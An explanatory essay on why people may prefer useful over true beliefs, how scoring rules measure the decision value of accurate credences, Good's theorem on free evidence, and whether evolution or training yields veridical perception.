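# Useful versus true beliefs, and what makes utility functions the same or different

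## Three ways to explain a preference for a useful belief

People judge a belief by whether it is true, or at least supported by the evidence, and by whether it does the believer any good. These two standards usually agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* notes that true beliefs about local geography help people get to work on time, while false ones send them the wrong way. Sometimes the standards conflict. A sick person who overestimates her chances may be more likely to recover than one who judges them correctly, and a person who dreads bad news may feel better for not having heard it.

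Someone who prefers the useful belief in such a case presents a puzzle for epistemology and decision theory. She may want ordinary things that a false belief helps her get, she may want the belief itself, or she may want nothing unusual and have reasoned badly. To choose among these explanations, one has to separate what she wants from what she takes to be true. The same difficulty arises in determining whether two agents want the same things, or how much their wants differ.

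### Credence, utility and two kinds of rationality

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences.

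Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a mushroom you have found, which is either a delicious paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Your credence that it is a paddy straw is 0.8. Eating a paddy straw has utility 1, death has utility −100, and going hungry has utility −1. The expected utility of eating the mushroom is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and the expected utility of leaving it is −1, so you should leave it, although it is probably delicious. This conclusion follows from the rule that rational agents choose an option with the greatest expected utility. The rule is part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though rival theories treat risk and imprecise probabilities differently.

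"Utility" in this sense covers whatever motivates the agent, including moral commitments and concern for strangers, rather than just pleasure or welfare. A description of an outcome therefore has to include everything she cares about. Schwarz illustrates this with two arrested suspects who must each decide whether to confess. Whatever her partner does, a suspect does better to confess if she cares only about her own sentence, but to stay silent if she wants the two sentences to add up to as little as possible. The police make the same offer in both cases, and only what she cares about differs. An agent may also care about what she herself believes, in which case the description of an outcome has to include her beliefs.

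Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs as the evidence supports them. Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's ends, given one's beliefs. A person can have either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic, his action fits his desire and his belief perfectly well; what has gone wrong is the belief. (Some philosophers would add that he has no real reason to mix that drink. They use "reason" for what the facts recommend, which is a different question from whether his choice makes sense by his own lights.)

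Yudkowsky (2007), in *Purpose and Pragmatism*, argues that usefulness for prediction is among the best signs that a belief is true, but is not truth itself. Defining truth as usefulness would make the puzzle disappear, and the definition is tempting because good predictions and successful plans usually rest on true beliefs. He compares this confusion of the sign with the thing itself to treating the drive to the supermarket as eating the chocolate, when the supermarket may have run out.

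### A patient who does better by overrating her chances

The philosopher Roderick Firth described a man, John Doe, who has a usually fatal illness and is deeply convinced that he will recover, which may help him do so. In *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, Lee (2024) puts John's chance of recovery at 10 percent without the belief and 30 percent with it. The belief improves his prospects but is still probably false. If it raised his chance to 95 percent, it would be both useful and probably true, and there would be no conflict.

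John's only decision is what to believe. Most beliefs also affect other choices, and a false belief makes some of those choices worse, so a fuller example needs a choice that depends on the belief.

Suppose a woman's evidence supports a 0.3 chance of recovering from an illness. If her credence in recovery were 0.9, her real chance would rise to 0.4. Her utility is 1 if she recovers and 0 if she dies. She can put her affairs in order, which lowers her utility by 0.05 whether she lives or dies. If she dies without doing so, that lowers her utility by 0.2. Here "the true belief" means the credence of 0.3 that her evidence supports, and "the confident belief" means the credence of 0.9, although strictly speaking a credence is neither true nor false.

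With the true belief, she expects 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 if she prepares and 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16 if she does not, so she prepares. With the confident belief, she thinks death is unlikely and expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 if she prepares and 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88 if she does not, so she leaves her affairs as they are. But her real chance of survival is then 0.4, which makes her real expected utility 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. This is far less than the 0.88 she expects, but more than the 0.25 she would get with the true belief.

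| | True belief (0.3) | Confident belief (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of recovery | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Does she prepare? | Yes | No |
| Expected utility if dying unprepared costs 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Expected utility if dying unprepared costs 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The confident belief does her both good and harm. It adds 0.1 to her chance of recovery. But a woman who knew that her chance was now 0.4 would prepare, and would expect 0.35, so her overconfidence costs her 0.07 through a bad decision. (The philosopher Allan Gibbard calls the value that a credence has through the choices it leads to its guidance value, and any other value, such as the boost to her health, its side value.)

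Small changes in how bad it is to die unprepared can reverse the result. If the loss from dying unprepared is 0.3, the confident woman still does not prepare, her real prospect drops to 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22, and the true belief is better. The two beliefs are equally good when the loss is 0.25. Above 0.5, the confident belief is better again, because even a woman who puts her risk of death at one in ten then thinks it worth preparing, and she gets the better health without the bad decision. The confident belief is worse only when the loss is between 0.25 and 0.5, which is large enough to outweigh the health benefit but too small to make her prepare.

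### Means, end or fault

Suppose a doctor meets such a woman and finds her confident. She talks about next summer, has not written a will, and shows no wish to think otherwise. Why does she favour the confident belief?

The woman may want the confident belief only as a means to her ordinary ends. Schwarz distinguishes basic desires from derived ones. Someone hanging a picture wants a hammer only because he wants the picture up and thinks he needs a hammer to do it. On this explanation, the woman's desire for the belief is derived in the same way. Her utility function, like most people's, contains recovery, the trouble of preparing and the harm of dying unprepared, and she favours the confident belief because 0.28 is more than 0.25. If the harm of dying unprepared rose to 0.3, she would favour the true belief.

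She need not think that the evidence supports a credence of 0.9. Several philosophers whom Lee discusses distinguish reasons to believe something, which bear on whether it is true, from reasons to make oneself believe it, which are ordinary reasons for action. Her reasons are of the second kind. She probably cannot become confident just by deciding to, but she could go to a hypnotist or spend her time only with cheerful people.

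She may instead value the belief for its own sake. For example, she may think of herself as a fighter and regard doubt as surrender. Her utility function then includes the belief, so "dies confident" and "dies doubting" are different outcomes with different numbers. The mathematics stays the same. Schwarz gives the example of an agent with two basic desires, to be free of pain and to be admired, whose utility function assigns a number to each of the four combinations. A desire to hold a certain belief can replace the desire for admiration. Suppose that holding the confident belief is worth an extra 0.1 to her. Then she prefers it even when dying unprepared lowers her utility by 0.3, since 0.22 + 0.1 is more than 0.25. She accepts a worse result for health and preparation taken together in order to hold the belief.

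The remaining explanation is that she has made a mistake. Schwarz observes that real people, unlike the model's ideal agents, neglect base rates (how common something is in the relevant group), overlook the bias of their sources and ignore evidence against their opinions. Perhaps the woman has read a dozen cheerful accounts by survivors and forgotten that those who died could not write one. Her mistake has no purpose, just as people have no purpose in failing to see that 82,717 is 181 × 457. She would be just as confident if confidence did nothing for her health, so any benefit is luck. When dying unprepared carries a penalty of 0.3, her confidence leaves her worse off by her own standards. Strictly, she prefers the confident belief because she thinks it is correct, not because it is useful or dear to her.

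Whether a choice looks like a mistake depends partly on what the observer puts in the utility function. Schwarz discusses Emily, who has no preference between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red, and then refuses a pound to swap. She is inconsistent if only mugs and money count, but not if she also dislikes giving up things she owns. The patient who holds on to her confidence at a loss can be read in the same two ways, and a doctor can't tell which is right just from the fact that she holds on to it.

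### Two tests

One test is to offer her the health benefit without the belief. Imagine a drug that raises her chance of recovery to 0.4 whatever she believes, but that she can have only if she gives up her confidence and accepts the true figure. With the drug, she would prepare and expect 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. If she keeps the confident belief, she goes without the drug and expects 0.28, as before.

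A woman who wanted the belief only for her health gives it up. A woman who values the belief itself at 0.1 keeps it, because 0.28 + 0.1 is more than 0.35. A woman who has misread her evidence also keeps it, because she thinks her chance is already 0.9 and does not see an offer of 0.4 as an improvement.

The offer has to replace everything the belief does for her. Firth's John Doe may be more cheerful because of his optimism, and his cheerfulness may comfort his family. Someone who wants a belief for the sake of such cheerfulness will refuse a drug that acts only on the illness, and a careless observer will conclude that she wants the belief for its own sake. The size of the offer matters too. A woman who valued her confidence at only 0.02 would accept the drug, so her choice would not reveal her attachment to the belief.

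The other test is to show her the evidence clearly. The doctor goes through the records of a hundred patients like her, seventy of whom died. If she has simply misjudged the odds, she corrects herself and calls a lawyer. If she wants the belief for its own sake, she avoids looking, for example by canceling the appointment or changing the subject when the folder comes out. A woman who wants the belief for her health also has a motive to look away, as long as confidence is her only way to improve her odds. This is a reason to offer the drug first, because once she has it, she benefits from knowing her real chances and preparing for them.

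In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review many situations in which people turn down free information that could improve their decisions. Some people do so for strategic reasons, but the review also traces avoidance to beliefs that enter the utility function directly.

Huntington disease is a case similar to the patient's. It is a hereditary neurological disorder that cuts healthy life expectancy to about 50, and a cheap, quick genetic test predicts it perfectly. Yet *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, found that fewer than 10 percent of people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Untested people are optimistic about their chances. Oster and colleagues found that they make decisions about children, savings and work as if they did not have the disease, much as the woman does when she does not write a will. People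 who know that they have the disease behave quite differently.

It is less clear which explanation fits the people who decline the test. Error alone seems unlikely to explain their choice, since people who had merely misjudged their odds would have little reason to decline a cheap test that settles the matter. But error may play some part. According to a 2012 summary of the study by NBER, the US research organisation that issued it as a working paper, untested people put their risk much lower than it objectively is, and people can refuse a test without also misjudging the odds. Nor does refusal show that they value the optimistic belief for itself. Someone may decline because dread would spoil her remaining healthy years, in which case ignorance is a means to enjoying them. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same behaviour, so we still need to examine whether behavioural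 tests of this kind can ever be conclusive.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Information corrects a fault, so the woman who forgot about the dead needs only to hear about them. Information can also change a derived desire. Schwarz imagines someone who wants to go to a party, stops wanting to when he hears that Bob will be there, and wants to go again when he hears about the free beer. His basic desires stay the same throughout. Similarly, the woman who wants her health stops wanting the confident belief once she hears about the drug.

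An end does not respond to evidence in this way. David Hume held that evidence and argument cannot show a basic desire to be mistaken. Philosophers still dispute whether reason puts any limits on such desires, but it is hard to think of a fact about survival rates that could show a woman she is wrong to want to die confident. Her doctor may think the desire is a bad one, and may be right. But she could accept every figure in the folder and still wish she had never seen it.

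## How true beliefs earn their value in decisions

The sick woman's false belief improved her odds but also led her to leave her affairs in disorder. Most false beliefs do only harm. For example, someone who thinks the last train leaves at midnight, when it leaves at eleven, misses it and has a long walk. So even an agent who does not care about truth for its own sake has a reason to want accurate credences, and under certain assumptions we can calculate how much they are worth to her.

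Such a calculation covers what Gibbard calls guidance value but leaves out side value, such as comfort or better health. A credence about tomorrow's weather has hardly any side value, so its worth depends on what it leads a person to carry, wear or cancel.

### Whether to take an umbrella

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, starts with a woman called Alice, who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are:

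| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is x, she expects −x − 2(1 − x) = x − 2 with the umbrella and −4x without it. The umbrella is better when x is above 0.4, so she takes it then and otherwise leaves it at home.

Nothing else about her credence matters here. If it rains, a credence of 0.35 is closer to the truth than one of 0.05, but Alice gets just as wet with either.

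Some of her losses don't depend on her credence. In rain she loses at least 1 whatever she does, so leaving the umbrella adds 3 to her loss. On a dry day, taking it adds 2. Levinstein calls the sum of these two added losses, 5, the stakes. Taking the umbrella needlessly accounts for 2/5 of the stakes, the same fraction as the cutoff. The two fractions match in any choice between two options. If the stakes are W and the agent should act when her credence is above q, then acting when the claim is false adds qW to her loss, and failing to act when it is true adds (1 − q)W.

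We can now grade a credence by the loss it causes. A credence of 0.4 or less gets a penalty of 3 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, while a higher credence gets 0 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. A formula that grades credences against the truth in this way is a scoring rule. (Here the grades are penalties, so lower is better.)

Suppose Alice's credence is 0.3 and she considers acting on a different number. Any number up to 0.4 gives her an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and any higher number gives her 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. She therefore expects her own credence to do at least as well as any other, and this holds whatever her credence is. A scoring rule with this property is proper. It is strictly proper if she expects her own credence to do better than every other. The umbrella rule is not strictly proper, because Alice expects 0.1 to do as well as 0.3.

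### From one decision to many

Alice usually does not know which decisions will depend on her credence. She may have to choose whether to walk or drive, or whether to take a bet whose price the bookmaker has not yet named. Levinstein imagines an agent who thinks she is equally likely to face a small decision (stakes of 1, cutoff of 1/2) or a large one (stakes of 15, cutoff of 2/3). The table shows her average loss over the two decisions. The last column shows her expected loss from acting on each range of credences if her actual credence is 0.6.

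| Credence acted on | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Expected loss at credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 5.25 | 2.10 |

Her own range does best, and it is narrower than the ranges in the umbrella problem because a second cutoff separates credences that would otherwise lead to the same choices. Each further possible decision narrows the ranges again. If the cutoff could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the ranges shrink to single points.

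To handle that case, Levinstein uses a function m(q), which is the probability density of facing a decision with cutoff q, multiplied by the stakes the agent expects such a decision to have. It is high where she expects many decisions, or weighty ones, to depend on whether her credence is above q. The average losses are then

g1(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

g0(x) = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

Here g1(x) is the penalty for having credence x in a claim that turns out true, and g0(x) is the penalty if it turns out false. When the claim is true, the agent wrongly fails to act in every decision with a cutoff q above x, and each mistake loses her 1 − q per unit of stakes. When it is false, she wrongly acts in every decision with a cutoff q below x, and each mistake loses her q per unit of stakes.

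These two formulas always make up a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if m is positive almost everywhere. Levinstein adapts this theorem from Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). It follows from how expected loss changes when an agent with credence x acts on some other number y. She expects to lose x·g1(y) + (1 − x)·g0(y), and the slope of this expression as y changes is (y − x)·m(y). Where m is positive, the slope is negative when y is below x and positive when y is above it, so her expected loss falls as y approaches her own credence and rises afterwards. It stays flat only where m is zero, because no decision there depends on the difference.

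Even if the agent doesn't care about truth and only wants things like staying dry or winning bets, she will grade credences by how close they come to the truth, and she will expect her own to score best.

Different expectations about future decisions lead to different scoring rules. If m is a constant c, the integrals give g1(x) = c(1 − x)²/2 and g0(x) = cx²/2. This is c/2 times the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Levinstein describes a bet where the average loss, compared with always choosing correctly, equals the Brier score in dollars. The bet pays $2 if the claim is true and is offered at a random price between $0 and $2. Someone with a credence of 0.3 buys it whenever it costs less than 60 cents, so her average loss is 49 cents if the claim is true and 9 cents if it is false.

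If m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), the factors cancel to leave g1(x) = −ln x and g0(x) = −ln(1 − x), which is the log score. This m grows without limit near 0 and 1, so the log score suits an agent who expects important decisions about claims that are almost certainly true or almost certainly false. It gives an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in something that then happens. One critic in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds it unacceptable to treat this mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

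Levinstein doubts that either formula fits a real person exactly. It matters a good deal to a homeowner whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because she might buy insurance in only one of those cases. But she will act the same way whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. Her m resembles that of the log score for fairly small probabilities, but is almost zero for extremely small ones.

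Conversely, every proper scoring rule, apart from a few degenerate ones, measures the losses from some set of decisions. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) contains a very short proof of a general version. For any proper scoring rule, the proof uses a contrived decision in which the agent names a credence and then receives the penalty that the rule assigns to it. Because the rule is proper, her best option is to name her own credence, so her losses from this decision are the rule's penalties.

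The converse lets people work out which decisions a score is suited to. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies it to medical classifiers, where missing a disease and raising a false alarm do different amounts of harm. One common score, the AUC-ROC, measures how well a classifier ranks people with a condition above people without it. If the classifier's probabilities match the actual frequencies, this score amounts to averaging over different assumptions about how the two harms compare, with weights that a clinic would not want.

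### Gibbard's argument

Many philosophers hold that accuracy is good in itself, whether or not it helps anyone make decisions. Epistemic utility theory builds on this idea. It uses the methods of decision theory to evaluate credences by their epistemic value, rather than acts by their practical results (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011). Its supporters hope to derive the rules of rational credence from the value of accuracy alone.

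Gibbard argued in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007) that a bare concern for truth is too weak to make an agent want credences that fit her evidence. Suppose an agent values accuracy linearly, so that every step towards the truth counts equally. A credence of y is then worth y to her if the claim is true and 1 − y if it is false. If her own credence is 0.6, she expects a credence of y to be worth 0.6y + 0.4(1 − y) = 0.4 + 0.2y. This rises with y, from 0.52 at her own credence to 0.6 at certainty. She would therefore take a pill that made her certain, even though she knows her evidence does not support certainty.

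Measuring error linearly gives even stranger results when there are several claims. Levinstein imagines someone drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent who gives each colour a credence of 1/3 is off by 4/3 in total, whichever ball is drawn. If she gave each colour a credence of 0, she would be off by only 1. By this measure, she would be closer to the truth if she were sure that none of the balls would be drawn, even though one must be.

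The Brier score avoids both results. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 from her own credence and 0.4 from certainty, so she doesn't take the pill. But it is hard to see why someone who cares only about being close to the truth should use squared distance instead of plain distance, when both shrink with every step towards the truth.

The accuracy measures that make an agent content with her own credence, in the sense that she expects it to score better than any other, are the strictly proper scoring rules. Schervish's theorem and its converse show that these are exactly the measures that could represent a credence's value as a guide to action over some range of possible decisions. So an agent who is content with her credences values accuracy just as she would if she wanted it for guiding her decisions.

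This does not show that she wants it for that reason. A squared penalty may measure what she expects to lose on bets, but a person could also dislike error in exactly that way without having any bets in mind, and the mathematics would be the same in both cases.

Philosophers who treat accuracy as a final good can also rule out the linear measure without mentioning decisions. Joyce gives one such argument in *Accuracy and Coherence*, and Richard Pettigrew extends it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. Suppose an agent learns only that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. The only rational credence in heads is then 0.6. If another credence were at least as good from her point of view on some measure of epistemic value, she would be permitted to switch to it, and 0.6 would not be the only rational credence. The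 right measure must therefore be strictly proper.

A common objection is that not every set of credences could match the chances. For example, it is doubtful whether claims in ethics or mathematics have chances.

Pettigrew and Robert Williams instead draw on Frank Ramsey's remark that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Suppose someone must give three claims the same credence, x, and two of them are true. They require that the most accurate choice be 2/3. The linear measure fails this test because the total error, 2(1 − x) + x, is smallest when x is 1. The Brier penalty, 2(1 − x)² + x², is smallest at 2/3. Among continuous measures that add up the penalties for separate claims, exactly the strictly proper ones pass the test.

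Both arguments rule out the linear measure, but each relies on an assumption beyond closeness to truth. Joyce's argument adds a rule about how to respond to known chances, and the toadstool test adds a link between credences and proportions. Gibbard therefore seems right that closeness alone is not enough, but it is less clear that guidance has to supply what is missing.

*Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) keeps truth as the aim but brings back choices, in the form of guesses with no practical stakes. On Horowitz's account, a credence is accurate to the extent that it licenses true guesses when the agent has to pick one of two claims. Gabrielle Kerbel turned this idea into a score. The agent repeatedly guesses between the claim in question and another claim whose chance she knows, getting one point for each true guess, and Kerbel averages the results over all chances from 0 to 1. The score is strictly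 proper. It is the Brier score in another form, since for an agent with credence x in the claim, the average shortfall from a perfect score is (1 − x)²/2 if the claim is true and 1/2 + x²/2 if it is false.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, doubt that purely epistemic value can be measured numerically. Ordinary utilities get their numbers from preferences among lotteries. To find out how much more someone likes oranges than apples, one asks what risk of getting nothing she would accept for a better chance of an orange. If epistemic value doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, as its defenders maintain, it is unclear what could replace the lotteries. The practical account avoids this difficulty because it measures penalties in ordinary utility.

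On the practical account, someone who works to form accurate credences need not have truth in her utility function. Wanting accuracy even where it could not guide her decisions would be better evidence that she values truth itself. For example, Levinstein notes that people hardly ever have to bet on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. Someone who would pay to know the answer, with no bet to settle, probably wants to know it for its own sake.

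### Why free information never hurts

If accurate credences help people choose well, information should help too. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she decides.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, a horse's probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it is as correct as its probability given everything known about the race. Yet everyone would rather base a bet on the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had reached similar answers before Good, including Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

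Suppose Alice's credence in rain is 0.3. If she decides now, she expects −1.7 with the umbrella and −1.2 without it, so she leaves it. If she could first learn for certain whether it will rain, she would take the umbrella only on a wet day, and would expect 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.3. Learning the truth is therefore worth 0.9 to her, which equals the loss she expected from acting on her credence of 0.3, because perfect information removes all of that loss.

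The table below shows the main idea of the proof. Each entry is the utility of an act in a given kind of weather, multiplied by the probability of that weather.

| | Umbrella | No umbrella | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Dry | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

Information lets Alice choose the better entry in each row, instead of having to choose a single column and accept its total. She cannot do worse with information, because she could still choose the same column every time.

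The general case works in the same way. Let Hᵢ be the possible states of the world, Eₖ the possible results of the observation, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j in state i. Suppose the agent observes Eₖ and then chooses act j. Her credence in each state is then P(Hᵢ | Eₖ), and multiplying by the probability of getting that result gives P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ | Hᵢ). The contribution of act j and result k to her expected utility is therefore

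v(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

If she chooses now, she expects maxⱼ Σₖ v(j, k), the best of the column totals. If she looks at the evidence first, she expects Σₖ maxⱼ v(j, k), the sum of the best entries in the rows. The second is never less than the first, and they are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result, in which case she didn't need the evidence.

Relevant evidence is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. If a forecast is right 80 percent of the time on both rainy and dry days, a prediction of rain raises Alice's credence from 0.3 to about 0.63, and she takes the umbrella. Her expected utility with the forecast is −0.76, which is 0.44 higher than without it, so the forecast is worth 0.44. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, a prediction of rain would raise her credence to about 0.39, just below the cutoff for taking the umbrella. She would leave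 the umbrella at home whatever the forecast, so she would have no reason to pay for it.

An agent who doesn't yet know what she will use her credence for can value evidence with her scoring rule. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won. She can either find out who pitched, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20 percent chance of learning the result. By the Brier score, finding out who pitched is better, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 compared with 0.2 for the chance of learning the result. By the log score, the chance of learning the result is slightly better, with an expected penalty of about 0.55 compared with 0.56. So two people who have the same credences and seek only accuracy can reasonably seek different evidence, because they expect to face different decisions and therefore score accuracy differently.

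Good's proof assumes that the agent will use the evidence properly. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner is better off not looking, and so is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option. The proof also assumes that observing doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

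### Three assumptions

Levinstein states three assumptions behind his calculation, and two of them exclude the sick woman's case.

One assumption is that acts do not change the state of the world that the credence is about. Alice can take her umbrella without affecting the weather. But if someone is considering bribing her boss for a promotion, her chance of promotion depends on what she does. She therefore needs two credences in being promoted, one for the case in which she pays the bribe and one for the case in which she does not.

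Good's theorem can also fail when an act is evidence about the state without affecting it. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a second box containing $1,000. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well the agent can expect things to go given that he performs it, so the act counts as evidence about the world. According to Skyrms, an agent who follows this theory will refuse to look, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, which would be evidence that the closed box is empty. Good's theorem therefore fails for evidential decision theory. Skyrms shows that it holds for causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they bring about,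 provided that the information is really free.

Another assumption is that the agent's credences do not affect whether the claim is true. This holds for a coin toss but not for the sick woman, whose confidence raised her chance of recovery. None of the scoring rules in this section include that benefit in her score.

The remaining assumption is that beliefs have no value of their own. Levinstein leaves out, for example, the pleasure a person gets from being confident that their colleagues like them. Together with the assumption that credences do not affect the facts, this removes side value from the calculation and leaves only guidance value. Good's theorem also depends on this assumption, because it applies only when getting the evidence has no downside, and an unpleasant change in belief is a downside. Someone who would live in dread after a bad result can therefore turn down a free Huntington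 test without contradicting the theorem.

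## Whether selection and training for success produce true beliefs

Unlike Alice, a frog or a neural network at the start of its training can't work out what an accurate credence is worth to it and go looking for evidence. Natural selection and machine training keep whatever leads to success, without comparing beliefs with the facts. Because accurate credences help with decisions, these processes might still produce them. Whether they do depends largely on how many different things the frog or the network has to be good at.

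### A frog that sorts pools by payoff

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection gives animals useful perceptions rather than true ones. According to his interface theory, perception resembles a computer desktop, where a folder icon is useful although nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) rejects the theory for human beings, but illustrates it with the example of a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty.

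Suppose salinity comes in eleven equally common levels, and laying eggs at levels 1 to 11 is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Berke and colleagues use these numbers as sample payoffs. The frog can see only two colours. It finds two pools with independent salinity levels and chooses the one whose colour has the higher average payoff. If both pools have the same colour, it chooses at random.

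The colours could show how salty the water is, with red for levels 1 to 5 and green for levels 6 to 11. Red pools are then worth 9.2 on average and green pools 11, so colour hardly helps. The frog's choice is worth 10.6 on average, compared with 10.2 for picking blindly. If green instead covers levels 4 to 8 and red covers both extremes, green pools are worth 17.6 on average and red pools 4, and the average for the frog's choice rises to 13.6. The best single cut along the salinity scale, between levels 3 and 4, gives only 11.9. So the frog lays its eggs most successfully if almost fresh water and very salty water look the same to it.

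### Two ways to act on a percept

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues also prove a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. It keeps the categories of perception fixed and compares two strategies for acting on them. An animal with the "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each percept, then chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An animal with the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

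In their example, an animal must choose between two percepts, A and B, each of which could come from any of three foods. The table shows the probability of each food given each percept.

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percept A | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Percept B | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

The most probable food behind A is worth 4 and the most probable food behind B is worth 3, so the truth strategy chooses A. But B is worth more on average, because the rare food worth 20 is more likely to be behind B.

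One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns at least as much against either kind of rival and more against one of them. A strictly dominant strategy eventually takes over a large population. In their theorem, Prakash and colleagues conclude that, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, fitness-only strictly dominates truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. By definition, no territory has a higher average payoff than the one fitness-only favours. Dominance can fail only when both strategies favour the same territory and compete for it, and they put the chance of that at 2/(n − 1).

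The theorem guarantees nothing with two or three percepts, as in the frog's case, but with 100 it guarantees dominance about 98 percent of the time. However, the calculation treats the two favourites as unrelated, which is doubtful because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. When a percept leaves little doubt about the state of the world, the two strategies will nearly always agree.

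It is also unclear whether the losing strategy should be called "truth". The fitness-only animal maximises expected utility using accurate credences. The other animal treats the most likely hypothesis as certain, like someone who eats the mushroom because it is probably a paddy straw. The theorem shows that treating a probable hypothesis as certain is a bad way to use evidence, not that accurate credences are bad to have.

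A defender of the interface theory could reply that the winning animal doesn't need credences, because it could be born with the numbers 5 and 6.6 attached to the two percepts and know nothing about foods. That works as long as the payoffs stay the same. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, since the comparison holds at every moment. But when the payoffs change, the animal needs new averages, and it needs the probabilities of the foods to calculate them.

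### One way of seeing, many goals

Berke and colleagues point out that the frog may also eat fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Suppose a meal is worth 20 at level 1, and its value falls by 2 with each further level, reaching 0 at level 11. The frog knows whether it is feeding or laying eggs and picks the better colour for the task, but the colours stay the same for both tasks.

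| Levels that share a colour | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8, and the two extremes | 13.6 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| 1–3, and 4–11 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| 1–5, and 6–11 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The colours that are best for laying eggs are useless for feeding, because with those colours red and green pools offer equally good meals on average. If the frog feeds and lays eggs equally often, it does better with a cut between levels 3 and 4, which keeps the levels in order.

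Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each of 1,000 agents started with a random assignment of red or green to each of eleven amounts of a resource. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faced between 2 and 11 of these amounts, knew the payoffs for the current task, and chose an item of the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents then had offspring in proportion to their total payoffs, and each inherited colour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of tasks, with 1,500 generations per run. They counted perception as accurate if a single threshold separated the red amounts from the green ones. Only about 1 percent of the possible assignments meet this standard, so accurate perception started at a disadvantage.

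With one task, the most common perception at the end was accurate in 8 percent of runs, often because the best amounts happened to lie near one end of the scale. The figure rose to 12 percent with 5 tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. The variety of tasks also matters. In separate runs with two tasks, accurate perception won every time when the payoff curves overlapped by about a tenth, 91 percent of the time when they overlapped by half, and only about 10 percent of the time when they were almost identical.

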